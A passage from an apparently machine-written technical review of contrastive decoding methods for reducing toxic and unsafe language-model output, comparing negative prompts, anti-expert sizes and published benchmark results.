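| None | 0.54 | 0.40 | – |
| Rewritten with a prompt only | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.845 |
| Rewritten with a prompt and soft contrastive decoding | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.847 |

This comparison is clearer evidence for the value of the persona than the one with UniDetox, because the prompt, source text and sampling temperature were the same. Subtraction accounted for most of the reduction and didn't make the rewritten text less similar to the original. GPT-2 XL's perplexity was also nearly the same after both kinds of training (15.8 and 15.9). The benefit was greater for the groups in the toxic model's training data than for disability, so covering more groups in that data would probably help.

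*Detoxification for LLM* selects tokens by the ratio of their toxic to base probability, as Bayes' rule would suggest, but penalises them by subtracting a multiple of the absolute value of the toxic model's logit. Adding the same constant to all of that model's logits would change these penalties, even though its probabilities would stay the same. The multiple depends on the distance between the toxic and base distributions, which the paper treats as a sign of toxicity risk, but this distance also grows when the models differ only in style or competence. The dynamic coefficient for images avoids this mistake because it rises only when the negative model predicts the content better than the ordinary one.

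## Does a prompt that evokes a worse persona give stronger suppression?

A developer who uses a prompt to evoke the persona can ask for an openly harmful assistant, describe a single fault, write nonsense or leave the negative prompt empty. If fidelity matters, the prompts that make a model behave worst on their own should also give the most suppression when the software subtracts them. In most experiments, subtracting the worst persona does give the most suppression, but often only by a small margin, and an empty prompt sometimes works equally well.

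### Four reverse prompts for one model

Zhong and colleagues tested various reverse prompts on 1,712 multiple-choice questions about responsible behaviour from CValues, a Chinese benchmark of human values. They measured how far each prompt lowered accuracy when the model followed it, and how far accuracy rose when ROSE subtracted it. Prompts that lowered accuracy more when followed tended to raise it more under ROSE, and the correlation was strong. But their description of the plot showing this omits the number of prompts, the model and the correlation coefficient, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

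In a separate test, ChatGPT reworded the hand-written bad persona eight times. On Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, the original and all eight rewordings beat ordinary decoding on CValues, with similar scores. The exact wording seems to matter little, but since all nine prompts describe the same persona, the test can't show whether a worse one would work better.

Their ablation on Alpaca-7B is more informative because it compares four very different negative prompts. The first was empty. For the second, ChatGPT replaced the words of the safety prompt with random ones but kept the sentence structure, which produced instructions for an acrobatic juggler. The third swapped the key words for their antonyms. The fourth was the hand-written persona, a dishonest, unhelpful assistant that obeys every command and ignores moral and legal limits. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CValues and on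 SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English.

| Negative prompt | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 68.8 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Empty | 71.4 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| Random words | 71.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Antonyms | 72.1 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Hand-written bad persona | 72.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

The four prompts rank in the same order in every column, as the fidelity explanation predicts. On CValues, however, most of the gain does not require a bad persona, since the empty prompt gains 2.6 points and the bad persona gains 3.7. The 1.1-point difference is about 18 questions, roughly the sampling error of a single score.

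### What does an empty prompt subtract?

An empty prompt would be a neutral control if the base distribution also came from a model without a prompt. In ROSE it comes from a model with a safety prompt. If $s$ is the safety prompt, $b$ the bad persona and $\varnothing$ no prompt at all, the difference that ROSE exploits has two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(w\mid s)}{p(w\mid b)} = \log\frac{p(w\mid s)}{p(w\mid \varnothing)} + \log\frac{p(w\mid \varnothing)}{p(w\mid b)}$$

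The first term on the right is the effect of the safety prompt, and the second is the effect of the persona with its sign reversed. Subtracting an empty prompt amplifies only the effect of the safety prompt. A bad persona adds to this only to the extent that it makes the model worse than it is with no prompt.

For Alpaca-7B, a prompt that evokes a worse persona hardly strengthens suppression. Zhong and colleagues report an accuracy on CValues of 68.8 per cent with the safety prompt, 65.8 with no prompt and 64.1 under the bad persona. Leaving out the safety prompt accounts for about two thirds of the total fall, which is close to the empty prompt's share of the gain. On DangerousQA, a set of 200 harmful questions, 69 per cent of answers were harmless with the safety prompt, 25 per cent with no prompt and 24 per cent under the bad persona. Alpaca had learned to follow instructions but not to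 refuse harmful ones, so it often gave harmful answers even without the bad persona. Because the empty prompt already produced a fairly good imitation of a harmful assistant, the narrow margin between the two negative prompts is weak evidence against the importance of fidelity.

Greedy decoding can also hide part of a persona's advantage. Suppose a reply to a harmful request can open only with a refusal or "Sure", and ROSE uses a coefficient of 0.5.

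| Probability that the reply opens with a refusal | Blunt request | Subtle request |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt, no subtraction | 40% | 20% |
| No prompt | 20% | 10% |
| Bad persona | 5% | 2% |
| Safety prompt, after subtracting the empty prompt | 57% | 43% |
| Safety prompt, after subtracting the bad persona | 74% | 64% |

Without subtraction, the model complies with both requests because a refusal is the less likely opening. Subtracting either the empty prompt or the bad persona makes it refuse the blunt request, so the persona's extra 17 points don't change the reply. Only subtracting the bad persona makes it refuse the subtle request. A worse persona therefore changes the reply only when subtracting the empty prompt isn't enough to cause a refusal, and a benchmark with few such questions will show little difference between the two.

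This also helps to explain why a large fall under the persona does not always mean a large gain from subtracting it. On DangerousQA, the bad persona lowered Alpaca-7B's score by 45 points, and subtracting it raised the score by 7.5. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test of when models refuse, the fall was only 13.5 points but the gain was 11.5. Across three open-ended tests and two sizes of Alpaca, the six falls that Zhong and colleagues report are almost uncorrelated with the gains. These figures compare tests rather than prompts, so they don't contradict the plot. Much of a large fall can come from questions that the model already answered safely with its safety prompt, and subtraction can't improve those answers.

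### When leaving out the prompt backfires

Results on SafetyBench show that subtracting an empty prompt can reduce accuracy. In English, the safety prompt raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 59.9 to 60.2 per cent. Subtracting the empty prompt then lowered it by 5.1 points. The safety prompt must have changed the model's predictions in many ways unrelated to the right answer. Subtraction amplified these changes along with the useful ones, and it amplified them a lot because ROSE uses a high coefficient for such tests.

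The random-word prompt is a useful control because it resembles the safety prompt in length and grammar but contains no coherent advice about safety. Subtracting it lost only 0.6 points, so most of the damage from the empty prompt probably came from the absence of a long opening instruction. In English, replacing the empty prompt with random words gained 4.5 points, and replacing the random words with the bad persona gained only another 1.1.

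Even that last point or so may not reflect safety. The hand-written persona also tells the model to answer confusing questions incorrectly and lets it share false information, so subtracting it could improve accuracy on any multiple-choice test. Subtracting it also raised Alpaca-7B's score on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests, from 37.3 to 43.2. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the reverse prompt brings out poor answers to general questions as well, which seems right, since it asks for an unhelpful assistant. Because the persona is worse in several respects at once, we can't tell from a higher score which of them mattered.

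### Optimising both prompts

Zhao and colleagues compared subtracting an empty prompt with subtracting a bad persona, which was a hand-written opposite of the safety prompt. They tested seven models on five sets of 100 harmful, open-ended questions. The average harmless rate was 0.714 with an ordinary safety prompt alone, 0.854 after subtracting the empty prompt, and 0.844 after subtracting the bad persona. The bad persona did better than the empty prompt on only three of the seven models, one of them by a negligible margin. With 3,500 answers per method, the one-point difference between the two averages is about the size of the sampling error, so the bad persona had no measurable advantage.

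Their own method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, reached 0.924. It replaces both hand-written prompts with learned vectors, much like DetoxiGen's virtual tokens, and takes less than three minutes to tune for each model. On its own, the optimised negative prompt produced more harmful answers than the hand-written opposite prompt, and the optimised safety prompt produced fewer than the ordinary safety prompt. The gain from 0.844 to 0.924 therefore comes from both a worse persona and a better safety prompt.

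To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues replaced one prompt at a time in two uncensored Llama models. The next table shows the percentage of harmless answers in this ablation and in their main results for the same models. The last column is the average over the same three sets of questions.

| Safety prompt | Negative prompt | Llama-2: AdvBench | Llama-2: Malicious Instruct | Llama-2: HarmfulQA | Llama-3: average |
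|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No subtraction | 52 | 51 | 36 | 72 |
| Ordinary | Empty | 84 | 88 | 91 | 91 |
| Ordinary | Hand-written opposite | 72 | 81 | 94 | 86 |
| Ordinary | Optimised | 82 | 82 | 87 | 90 |
| Optimised | Empty | 92 | 78 | 68 | 97 |
| Optimised | Hand-written opposite | 91 | 84 | 89 | 98 |
| Optimised | Optimised | 96 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| None | Optimised | 18 | 19 | 15 | 17 |

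On AdvBench, the safety prompt mattered more than the persona. Replacing the optimised persona with the hand-written opposite lowered Llama-2's harmless rate from 96 to 91 per cent, which is within the sampling error for 100 questions. Replacing the optimised safety prompt with the ordinary one lowered it to 82 per cent, and removing the safety prompt lowered it to 18. On HarmfulQA, by contrast, the ordinary safety prompt lowered the rate from 95 to 87 per cent, but an empty negative prompt lowered it to 68.

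The results with the ordinary safety prompt are harder to explain by fidelity alone, because the optimised persona did no better than an empty negative prompt. Llama-2 averaged 84 per cent with the optimised persona and 88 with the empty prompt, and Llama-3 averaged 90 and 91. A worse persona helped only with the optimised safety prompt. Llama-2's average then rose from 79 per cent with an empty negative prompt to 88 with the hand-written opposite and 95 with the optimised persona. Llama-3's average rose by only two points, since it was already at 97 per cent with an empty negative prompt.

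Zhao and colleagues attribute their results to a stronger contrast between safe and harmful behaviour. That explains why the fully optimised pair did best, but not why the worst persona had no advantage when paired with an ordinary safety prompt. Both results might depend on specificity, meaning how far the two prompts differ only in safety. The two optimised prompts are the same kind of learned vectors, tuned on the same small dataset, so they may share many irrelevant effects on the text, which subtraction would cancel. A learned prompt and a worded one would not share these effects. The same reasoning explains why DExperts works better with a matching expert. Nobody has tested this explanation for prompts, for instance by measuring how much each pair's outputs differ on harmless requests.

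As the last row of the table shows, subtracting the optimised persona with no safety prompt left at most 19 per cent of Llama-2's answers harmless, far fewer than the ordinary safety prompt achieves without subtraction. If the unprompted model opens with a refusal 5 per cent of the time and the persona does so 2 per cent of the time, subtraction at a coefficient of 0.5 raises the probability of a refusal to 27 per cent, but the model still complies under greedy decoding. Subtraction can make a refusal the most likely opening only if the model was already fairly likely to refuse.

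The persona does not need to imitate one particular model's harmful answers. When Zhao and colleagues tuned the prompts on answers from a different model, the steered models still gave harmless answers at least 90 per cent of the time on each of the three question sets. The prompts seem to capture a general readiness to comply or refuse rather than specific wording.

*On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that, in image generators, searching for a better negative prompt improved the match between images and their descriptions more than searching for a better positive prompt did. It suggests that this may be because the usual negative prompt is an empty string, which leaves more room for improvement. The search drew on antonyms, but not every word it chose was an opposite. For a picture of a very big building with a clock, the negative prompt included "tiny"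 but also "stale".

### Opposites and nonsense on ordinary tasks

The idea of subtracting a prompted version of the same model came from work on following instructions, not on safety. In *Instructive Decoding*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the formula that ROSE later adopted, usually with a coefficient of 0.3. They tested it on 119 kinds of task that were not in the models' training, such as writing titles and correcting grammar. The subtracted version was given a spoiled task instruction, which was either empty, cut and shuffled, replaced with a random word, or replaced with an order to always respond with the opposite of what is asked.

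The next table gives Rouge-L scores, which measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. The first four models were trained on other tasks from the same collection, but T0 and Alpaca were not. The last row gives the smallest model's scores on a different collection.

| Model | No subtraction | Empty | Random word | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct, 770 million parameters | 41.1 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.2 |
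| Tk-Instruct, 3 billion | 45.4 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| OpenSNI, 7 billion | 48.1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| T0, 3 billion | 26.6 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 23.6 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Tk-Instruct, 770 million, other collection | 43.3 | 44.6 | 44.4 | 43.4 |

Kim and colleagues found the same correlation as in the ROSE plot. The more a spoiled instruction lowered the score on its own, the more it raised the score when they subtracted it, and the opposite instruction ranked first on both measures. In two rows of the table, the opposite instruction didn't give the largest gain, although they say it consistently does, and in the last row it gave almost none. In the other six rows, an empty instruction achieved between 62 and 98 per cent of the opposite instruction's gain. This percentage was highest for Alpaca, which also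 had by far the most to gain.

Results for separate kinds of task suggest that the four negative instructions work in much the same way. In OpenSNI, all four raised the score for judging answerability (whether a question can be answered) from 54.4 to between 61.0 and 62.3, and lowered the score for word analogies from 43.3 to between 34.0 and 35.2. If the request for an opposite answer were the main cause, it should produce different gains and losses from an empty or shuffled instruction. None of the four gives the model a proper description of the task, and this probably accounts for most of the effect.

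The "opposite" instruction also doesn't fully specify an opposite. It tells the model to be contrary without describing the task, which leaves unspecified what the model should get wrong. Kim and colleagues found no improvement on yes-or-no style tasks when they added the original instruction, even though this should have made a faithful opposite easier to produce. They suspect that the original instruction made the negative predictions more like the ordinary ones, changing their strength but not their direction.

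A negative prompt helps less when it makes the model better at the task. When the ordinary prompt included two worked examples, Kim and colleagues tried the negative prompt with and without the same examples. Including them lowered the final score in all six comparisons, across three models and two kinds of negative prompt. In the smallest model, the score fell below that of ordinary decoding. This supports the idea that a worse negative prompt is more useful, but "worse" here means less able to do the task rather than more hostile.

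### A negative prompt with nothing wrong with it

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on the chatbot GPT4All-J, using its default system prompt as the negative instead of a bad persona. They combined 25 edited system prompts, such as one asking for an enthusiastic response, with 46 user questions. For each of 1,740 random combinations, they generated one answer with guidance and one without. 71 people compared the paired answers without knowing which was which, casting 611 votes.

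At the best strength, $\gamma = 3$, people thought the guided answer followed the system prompt better in 75 per cent of comparisons. The guided answer was no less relevant to the question, with 52 per cent preferring it on that measure. Each answer used one of six strengths, so the 75 per cent is probably based on about a hundred votes, with a sampling error of around four points. It is still well above chance.

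The edited prompt and the default prompt differed by little more than the word that described the wanted manner, so the contrast was highly specific. It produced a sad chatbot without a prompt for a cheerful one. Sanchez and colleagues did not try the opposite manner as a negative, so a more extreme contrast might have worked better. They also tested a style that the developer wants to add. To avoid insults, a developer would need a system prompt that already discourages them, and subtracting the default prompt would only strengthen that system prompt's effect.

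### When the persona has to do all the work

Self-debiasing offers a cleaner test because its base distribution comes from the model without any safety prompt. An empty negative prompt would give identical predictions and no suppression, so the suppression that Schick and colleagues measured must have come from the text they added to describe the bad behaviour. They did not test an equally long string of random words, so some of the effect could come from the mere presence of extra text. That seems unlikely to explain much, since self-debiasing penalises only words that the added text makes more likely, and there is no obvious reason random words would make insults more likely.

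They also compared full descriptions, such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", with bare keywords. They placed the eight keywords, including "rude", "hateful" and "violent", in brackets before the text.

| Negative prompts | Average share of flagged continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Keywords, λ = 100 | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| Descriptions, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
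| Descriptions, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |

At the same coefficient, descriptions gave more suppression but also a higher perplexity. A fairer comparison is between keywords at 100 and descriptions at 50, where the descriptions did slightly better on both measures. Schick and colleagues conclude that language models can make use of more than simple keywords. However, the advantage is only 1.5 points, and the descriptions came, with small changes, from the definitions used by Perspective API, which also scored the results. The advantage may therefore reflect fidelity to Perspective API's definition of toxicity rather than to toxic writing in general.

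Results on the stereotype test CrowS-Pairs give another hint. At $\lambda = 50$, self-debiasing brought RoBERTa-large 6.7 points closer to an unbiased score, compared with 3.7 for BERT-base and 3.3 for BERT-large. RoBERTa had trained on web pages as well as the books and encyclopaedia articles used for BERT. Schick and colleagues suggest that it had therefore seen more biased text and could recognise and imitate bias better. But RoBERTa also started out more biased. As a share of each model's initial excess over an unbiased score, the reduction was 43 per cent for RoBERTa and about 35 per cent for the two BERT models, a much smaller difference. The explanation is a plausible guess, but the models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fidelity.

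Making a persona more hateful would not fix a mismatch between the persona and the behaviour being measured. On the same test, self-debiasing made all three models worse for stereotypes about sexual orientation, in BERT-base by 9.5 points. The negative prompt described text that discriminates against people because of their sexual orientation, but in some pairs both sentences do that, one about gay men and the other about straight men. A faithful imitation of such discrimination would make both sentences more likely, so subtracting it would not reliably favour the less stereotyped one.

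### Will any weakened copy of the model do?

The results with empty and random prompts could mean that the persona hardly matters. On this view, a language model does better with a good prompt than with a poor one, and subtracting the poorly prompted version exaggerates whatever the good prompt contributed. The results on ordinary tasks, the narrow margin on CValues, and Zhao's comparisons with an ordinary safety prompt all fit this view well.

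The theory of exact removal also suggests that something other than fidelity must contribute to the suppression. An unrelated negative prompt provides no evidence that the text is turning toxic, so the dynamic method of Koulischer and colleagues switches off for such prompts. Under ROSE, however, a negative prompt about a juggler raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy on CValues by 2.9 points. That gain must have come from the safety prompt, since the juggler had nothing to do with responsible behaviour.

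But a negative prompt must do more than make the model weaker. Using an empty prompt as the negative prompt lowered accuracy on SafetyBench, even though Alpaca-7B is slightly weaker without a prompt. Self-debiasing also has no positive prompt whose effect it could exaggerate. The negative prompt matters because it determines which differences the method amplifies. A bad persona is useful when it makes the model worse in the respect that needs correcting, and an empty prompt can do the same if the model misbehaves without instructions.

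Experiments that subtract smaller models support this. Zhong and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same instructions as Alpaca-7B and used it as the negative. ROSE did much better on two sets of harmful questions and on CValues. A small model is weaker at everything, including grammar and knowledge, so subtracting it does not single out harmful behaviour. However, it also has different weights, so it isn't strictly a weakened copy of the larger model, and this difference alone could make it less specific.

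Kim and colleagues gave the smaller model, whose predictions are subtracted, either the correct instruction or the opposite one. With the smallest model, the correct instruction worked slightly better, which they attributed to that model's poor ability to follow the opposite instruction. With larger subtracted models, the benefit shrank under the correct instruction, presumably because their predictions were closer to those of the model being steered, but it persisted under the opposite instruction. Subtracting a weak model can therefore help even without a bad prompt, but a capable model needs something to make its predictions worse, and a prompt can do this only if the model can follow it.

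Most studies measure only the finished answers. *PromptCD* (2026) measures how the negative prompt changes the probabilities of individual words, using questions for which the supplied text contradicts what the model has learned. The wanted answer is the one in the text. A negative prompt that told the model to rely on its own knowledge made the learned answer more likely and hardly changed the probability of the wanted one, which is close to ideal. A similar measurement for harmful requests would show whether a bad persona makes compliance more likely or just changes the probabilities of all the words in a refusal.

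*PromptCD* reports large safety gains but doesn't show how much of them came from the negative prompt. On SafeEdit, a set of 1,350 adversarial prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 41 to 97 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 10 to 39 per cent in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The comparison model had neither the positive nor the negative prompt, so the positive prompt could have produced much of the gain. *PromptCD* does test positive prompts alone on one set of questions about a supplied text. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the answer from the text 43 per cent of the time with neither prompt, 75 per cent with the better of two positive prompts and 76 per cent with PromptCD. Subtracting the negative prompt's predictions did more to suppress the answer the model had learned in training, which appeared 15 per cent of the time with that positive prompt and 6 per cent with PromptCD.

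A strong contrast between two prompts also makes the plausibility filter more important. *PromptCD* uses ROSE's formula with a filter added. Without the filter, the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that contained either the learned answer or the one in the text fell from 78 to 31 per cent, and the share for the other three models fell by 27 to 42 points. Evidently, two prompts to the same model can produce large disagreements over unlikely words, as two different models can. A more extreme persona could make these disagreements more common, which is a good reason to add a filter when using one.

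*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested ROSE and seven other methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It describes the safety gains from methods that adjust a model's output, including ROSE, as modest, usually with little loss of usefulness. The study used ROSE's original prompts, so a persona better suited to each model might have improved safety more.

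## How do the schemes behave as models grow?

Larger models generally follow prompts better, so a larger model might also produce a better toxic persona. It might recognise toxic text more reliably and suppress more toxicity when the software subtracts its toxic persona, though it could do the first without the second. Running a second copy of a very large model for every token takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to steer the model with a small anti-expert instead.

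### Recognising toxic text

Before trying to steer language models, Schick and colleagues tested whether the models can recognise toxic text, an ability they called self-diagnosis. Their prompt consisted of a quoted text, a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and the word "Answer:" at the end. They then compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

Schick and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a text had any of six attributes, such as threats and profanity. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 texts that Perspective API rated most likely to have it and the 10,000 it rated least likely, all written by GPT-2 models for the RealToxicityPrompts project. An answer was correct if it agreed with the API. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, was right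 72.7 per cent of the time on average, and the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model, was right 87.3 per cent of the time. Size may not explain all of the difference between GPT-2 XL and T5, because T5 reads a text in both directions and learned from different data.

These 20,000 texts per attribute included no borderline cases, so they were easier to judge than ordinary text. For toxicity, GPT-2 XL's scores correlated with the API's at 0.64. Gehman and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.65 between human annotators and the API, but they used a different, small sample, and leaving out borderline cases usually raises a correlation. The similarity between the two figures is therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-2 XL judged toxicity as well as people do.

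Small models also depended more on the wording of the question. When the question mentioned only "toxic language", without a definition, the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. Defining the attribute as "offensive, abusive or hateful language" helped the smaller models. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made nearly every model perform much worse, though the larger ones still did better than the smaller ones. A negative prompt that relies on one abstract word would therefore probably produce a poor persona in a small model.

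However, a model may be able to imitate toxic text even when it can't answer questions about it. The smallest GPT-2 failed at self-diagnosis, but Niu and colleagues turned the same model into an effective anti-expert by training virtual tokens on toxic comments. Subtracting this persona's predictions from the model's own roughly halved its average maximum toxicity. Poor recognition therefore seems to be more of a problem for personas created by a written prompt, because the model has to interpret the prompt.

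### Suppressing toxicity with the model's own persona

Schick and colleagues measured suppression in generated text only on GPT-2 XL. They write in their introduction that "large models in particular" can do both self-diagnosis and self-debiasing, but on generated text they compared model sizes only for self-diagnosis. Their closest size comparison for self-debiasing is the stereotype test, where BERT-large improved about as much as BERT-base, a model a third of its size. RoBERTa-large improved about twice as much as BERT-large but is hardly bigger, so something other than size must have made most of the difference.

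Zhong and colleagues tested ROSE on a wider range of sizes, using five families of chat models, each in two sizes, on the multiple-choice safety test SafetyBench. ROSE raised accuracy by an average of 1.06 points in the 7-billion-parameter models and 1.10 points in those with 13 to 20 billion. The larger models scored higher without ROSE (71.2 per cent against 64.6), so a similar gain removed a slightly larger share of their errors. About a third of the total gain in the smaller models came from a single result, for InternLM-chat-7B in Chinese.

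Their open-ended tests on two sizes of Alpaca are more relevant to a toxic persona, because the model has to write an answer. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Test and model | Safety prompt, no subtraction | Bad persona writing alone | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA, 7 billion | 69.0 | 24.0 | 76.5 |
| DangerousQA, 13 billion | 71.5 | 18.0 | 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA, 7 billion | 66.7 | 36.8 | 75.5 |
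| HarmfulQA, 13 billion | 60.3 | 26.4 | 74.3 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts, 7 billion | 76.5 | 63.0 | 88.0 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts, 13 billion | 74.5 | 47.0 | 85.5 |

The larger model gave fewer safe responses under the bad persona on all three tests, which fits the idea that larger models imitate a prompted persona more faithfully. Its gain from ROSE was bigger on DangerousQA and HarmfulQA and about the same on XSTest. But DangerousQA has only 200 questions, and on HarmfulQA the larger model started lower and finished slightly below the smaller one. These results are weak evidence that size helps, since they come from only two models in one family.

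Niu and colleagues made the most systematic comparison in their work on DetoxiGen. They paired every size of GPT-2 with anti-experts built on every size of GPT-2, then did the same with Llama-2. Every pair used a coefficient of α = 5 and 1,000 prompts. The tables show average maximum toxicity.

| Steered model | No steering | Anti-expert: Small | Anti-expert: Medium | Anti-expert: Large | Anti-expert: XL |
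|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.511 | 0.264 | 0.306 | 0.318 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.514 | 0.338 | 0.280 | 0.313 | 0.331 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.499 | 0.340 | 0.322 | 0.254 | 0.314 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.508 | 0.352 | 0.339 | 0.313 | 0.278 |

| Steered model | No steering | Anti-expert: 7B | Anti-expert: 13B | Anti-expert: 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.370 | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.287 |
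| Llama-2-13B | 0.371 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.295 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.371 | 0.295 | 0.293 | 0.277 |

Without steering, toxicity is nearly the same at every size within each family, so all models in a family have about the same room for improvement. When each GPT-2 model serves as its own anti-expert, toxicity ranges from 0.254 to 0.280 with no clear trend, although the largest model is thirteen times the size of the smallest.

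In Llama-2, however, the effect weakens as the model grows. Subtracting the model's own persona lowers average maximum toxicity by 35 per cent at 7 billion parameters, 33 per cent at 13 billion and only 25 per cent at 70 billion. After subtraction, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation is 10.4, 11.2 and 15.7 per cent respectively. The gap between the smallest and largest models is much larger than the sampling error for 1,000 prompts.

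Niu and colleagues don't explain this decline. They chose the coefficient using Llama-2-7B, and the 70-billion-parameter model might need a different one. They also used 100 virtual tokens and the same learning rate for every model, which may have given the largest model a weaker persona. A better-trained persona might remove the decline, but the results don't support the idea that self-subtraction improves automatically with size.

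### Using an anti-expert of another size

A small anti-expert can steer a much larger model, but in DetoxiGen it does so less well than one the same size as the model. GPT-2 XL's average maximum toxicity falls from 0.508 to 0.352 with an anti-expert built on GPT-2 Small and to 0.278 with one built on GPT-2 XL. The gap is smaller for Llama-2-70B, where the 7-billion-parameter anti-expert gives 0.295 and the 70-billion-parameter one gives 0.277. With either of these anti-experts, 15.7 per cent of prompts produce at least one toxic continuation. A developer who cared mainly about clearly toxic output could therefore use the smaller one and save much computation, although the tie may only mean that the larger anti-expert was poorly trained.

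Niu and colleagues conclude from the tables that larger models capture toxic writing better. They compare pairs in which two models swap roles. For example, average maximum toxicity is 0.330 when GPT-2 XL steers GPT-2 Small and 0.352 when GPT-2 Small steers GPT-2 XL. Toxicity is lower with the larger model as the anti-expert in seven of the nine such comparisons. But the swap also changes which model is steered, so the lower toxicity could also mean that smaller models are easier to steer.

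Comparing results within a single row avoids this problem because the steered model stays the same. For GPT-2 Small, average maximum toxicity rises steadily from 0.264 to 0.330 as the anti-expert grows. If the main influence were that larger anti-experts model toxicity better, toxicity should fall. It does fall for GPT-2 XL as the anti-expert grows, but each larger anti-expert is also closer in size to the steered model.

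The closeness in size between the anti-expert and the steered model, measured as a ratio, explains nearly all the results. The matched anti-expert does best in all seven rows, and among the others, the one closer in size does better in six. The exception is GPT-2 Medium, for which an anti-expert built on GPT-2 XL slightly outperforms one built on GPT-2 Small. Larger anti-experts may still be somewhat more faithful, since closeness can't explain why results differ when the two sizes are swapped, but any such advantage is smaller than the harm from a mismatch.

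Size mismatches between the anti-expert and the steered model are probably especially harmful in DetoxiGen, because at α = 5 it removes any word that is at least 1.2 times as likely under the anti-expert as under the steered model. Suppose toxic training makes an insult 1.5 times as likely. If the anti-expert was built on the steered model, the insult is removed. But a model of another size might have given the insult only 0.7 times the steered model's probability before the toxic training. The ratio is then only 1.05, and the insult keeps three quarters of its weight before renormalization. The same kind of difference between models can also remove a harmless word. Niu and colleagues tuned α only with matched models, so a different value might reduce the harm from a mismatch.

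They also write that matched pairs give the most fluent text in each row, but their perplexity figures support this in only three of the seven. GPT-2 XL's text, for instance, has a perplexity of 18.5 with the smallest anti-expert and 19.8 with the matched one.

The choice of scoring model makes these perplexities hard to interpret. GPT-2 XL scored the fluency of all the GPT-2 text, and Llama-2-7B scored the Llama-2 text. In six of the seven rows, the highest perplexity came from the anti-expert built on the scoring model. Subtracting a version of the scoring model's predictions moves the text away from what that model would predict, which could raise the perplexity even if a reader noticed no difference. Unsteered text from Llama-2-70B also has a higher perplexity than text from Llama-2-7B (22.4 against 19.7), although the larger model is more capable.

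### A small anti-expert with a matching expert

DExperts gives a different result. Liu and colleagues built expert and anti-expert pairs on three sizes of GPT-2 and used each pair to steer GPT-2 Large. The first three result columns come from the toxicity test and the last from the sentiment test, where the goal was to continue negative prompts positively.

| Pair built on | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Positive continuations of negative prompts |
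|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 31.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.5 | 33.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 36.4% |

The smallest pair suppresses toxicity slightly better than the largest, but the resulting text is less fluent. In DetoxiGen, by contrast, the small anti-expert steered GPT-2 Large much less effectively than the matched one.

The matching expert may account for this. Let $p$ be the large model's distribution, $p_S$ that of an ordinary small model and $p_S^-$ that of the same small model after toxic training. The contrast between the large model and the small anti-expert then has two parts:

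$$\log\frac{p(w)}{p_S^-(w)} = \log\frac{p(w)}{p_S(w)} + \log\frac{p_S(w)}{p_S^-(w)}$$

The first term on the right is the difference between the large and small models, and the second is the effect of toxic training. Subtracting a small anti-expert directly from a large model amplifies both. DExperts subtracts the small anti-expert from an equally small expert, so the effects of their size largely cancel.

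This is an inference, because nobody has isolated the effect. Liu and colleagues tested the anti-expert-only version with a large anti-expert but not with a small one. If the explanation is right, a small anti-expert without an expert should do clearly worse at steering GPT-2 Large. The higher perplexity of the small pair also suggests the cancellation is incomplete.

Size mattered more on harder tasks. On neutral prompts, all three pairs made about 94 per cent of continuations positive, but on negative prompts the large pair beat the small one by nearly five percentage points. The large pair was also better at turning positive prompts negative, leaving 36 per cent of continuations positive against 45 per cent for the small pair. Its text in the sentiment tests was less fluent, so part of its advantage may come from stronger steering rather than a better model of sentiment. The toxicity test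 used only non-toxic prompts, so the small pair's success there might not extend to toxic ones.

The large pair's success with GPT-3 Ada is little evidence that small specialists can steer a big model, because Ada was the smallest GPT-3 model OpenAI offered and OpenAI did not publish its size.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the DExperts formula with a much larger difference in size between the steering and steered models. Their expert was the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and they subtracted the ordinary version, from before chat training. They used this pair to steer the ordinary versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. On ToxiGen, which gives a model a list of hateful statements about a group to see whether it adds another, the share of toxic responses fell from 70.4 to 0.1 per cent for the 13B model and from 67.4 per cent to zero for the 70B model.

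So a pair of models can completely change the behaviour of one ten times their size. The subtracted model had no toxic training, however, and the expert probably did most of the work. Used alone, the small chat model also gave no toxic responses. Rearranging the formula makes its role clearer:

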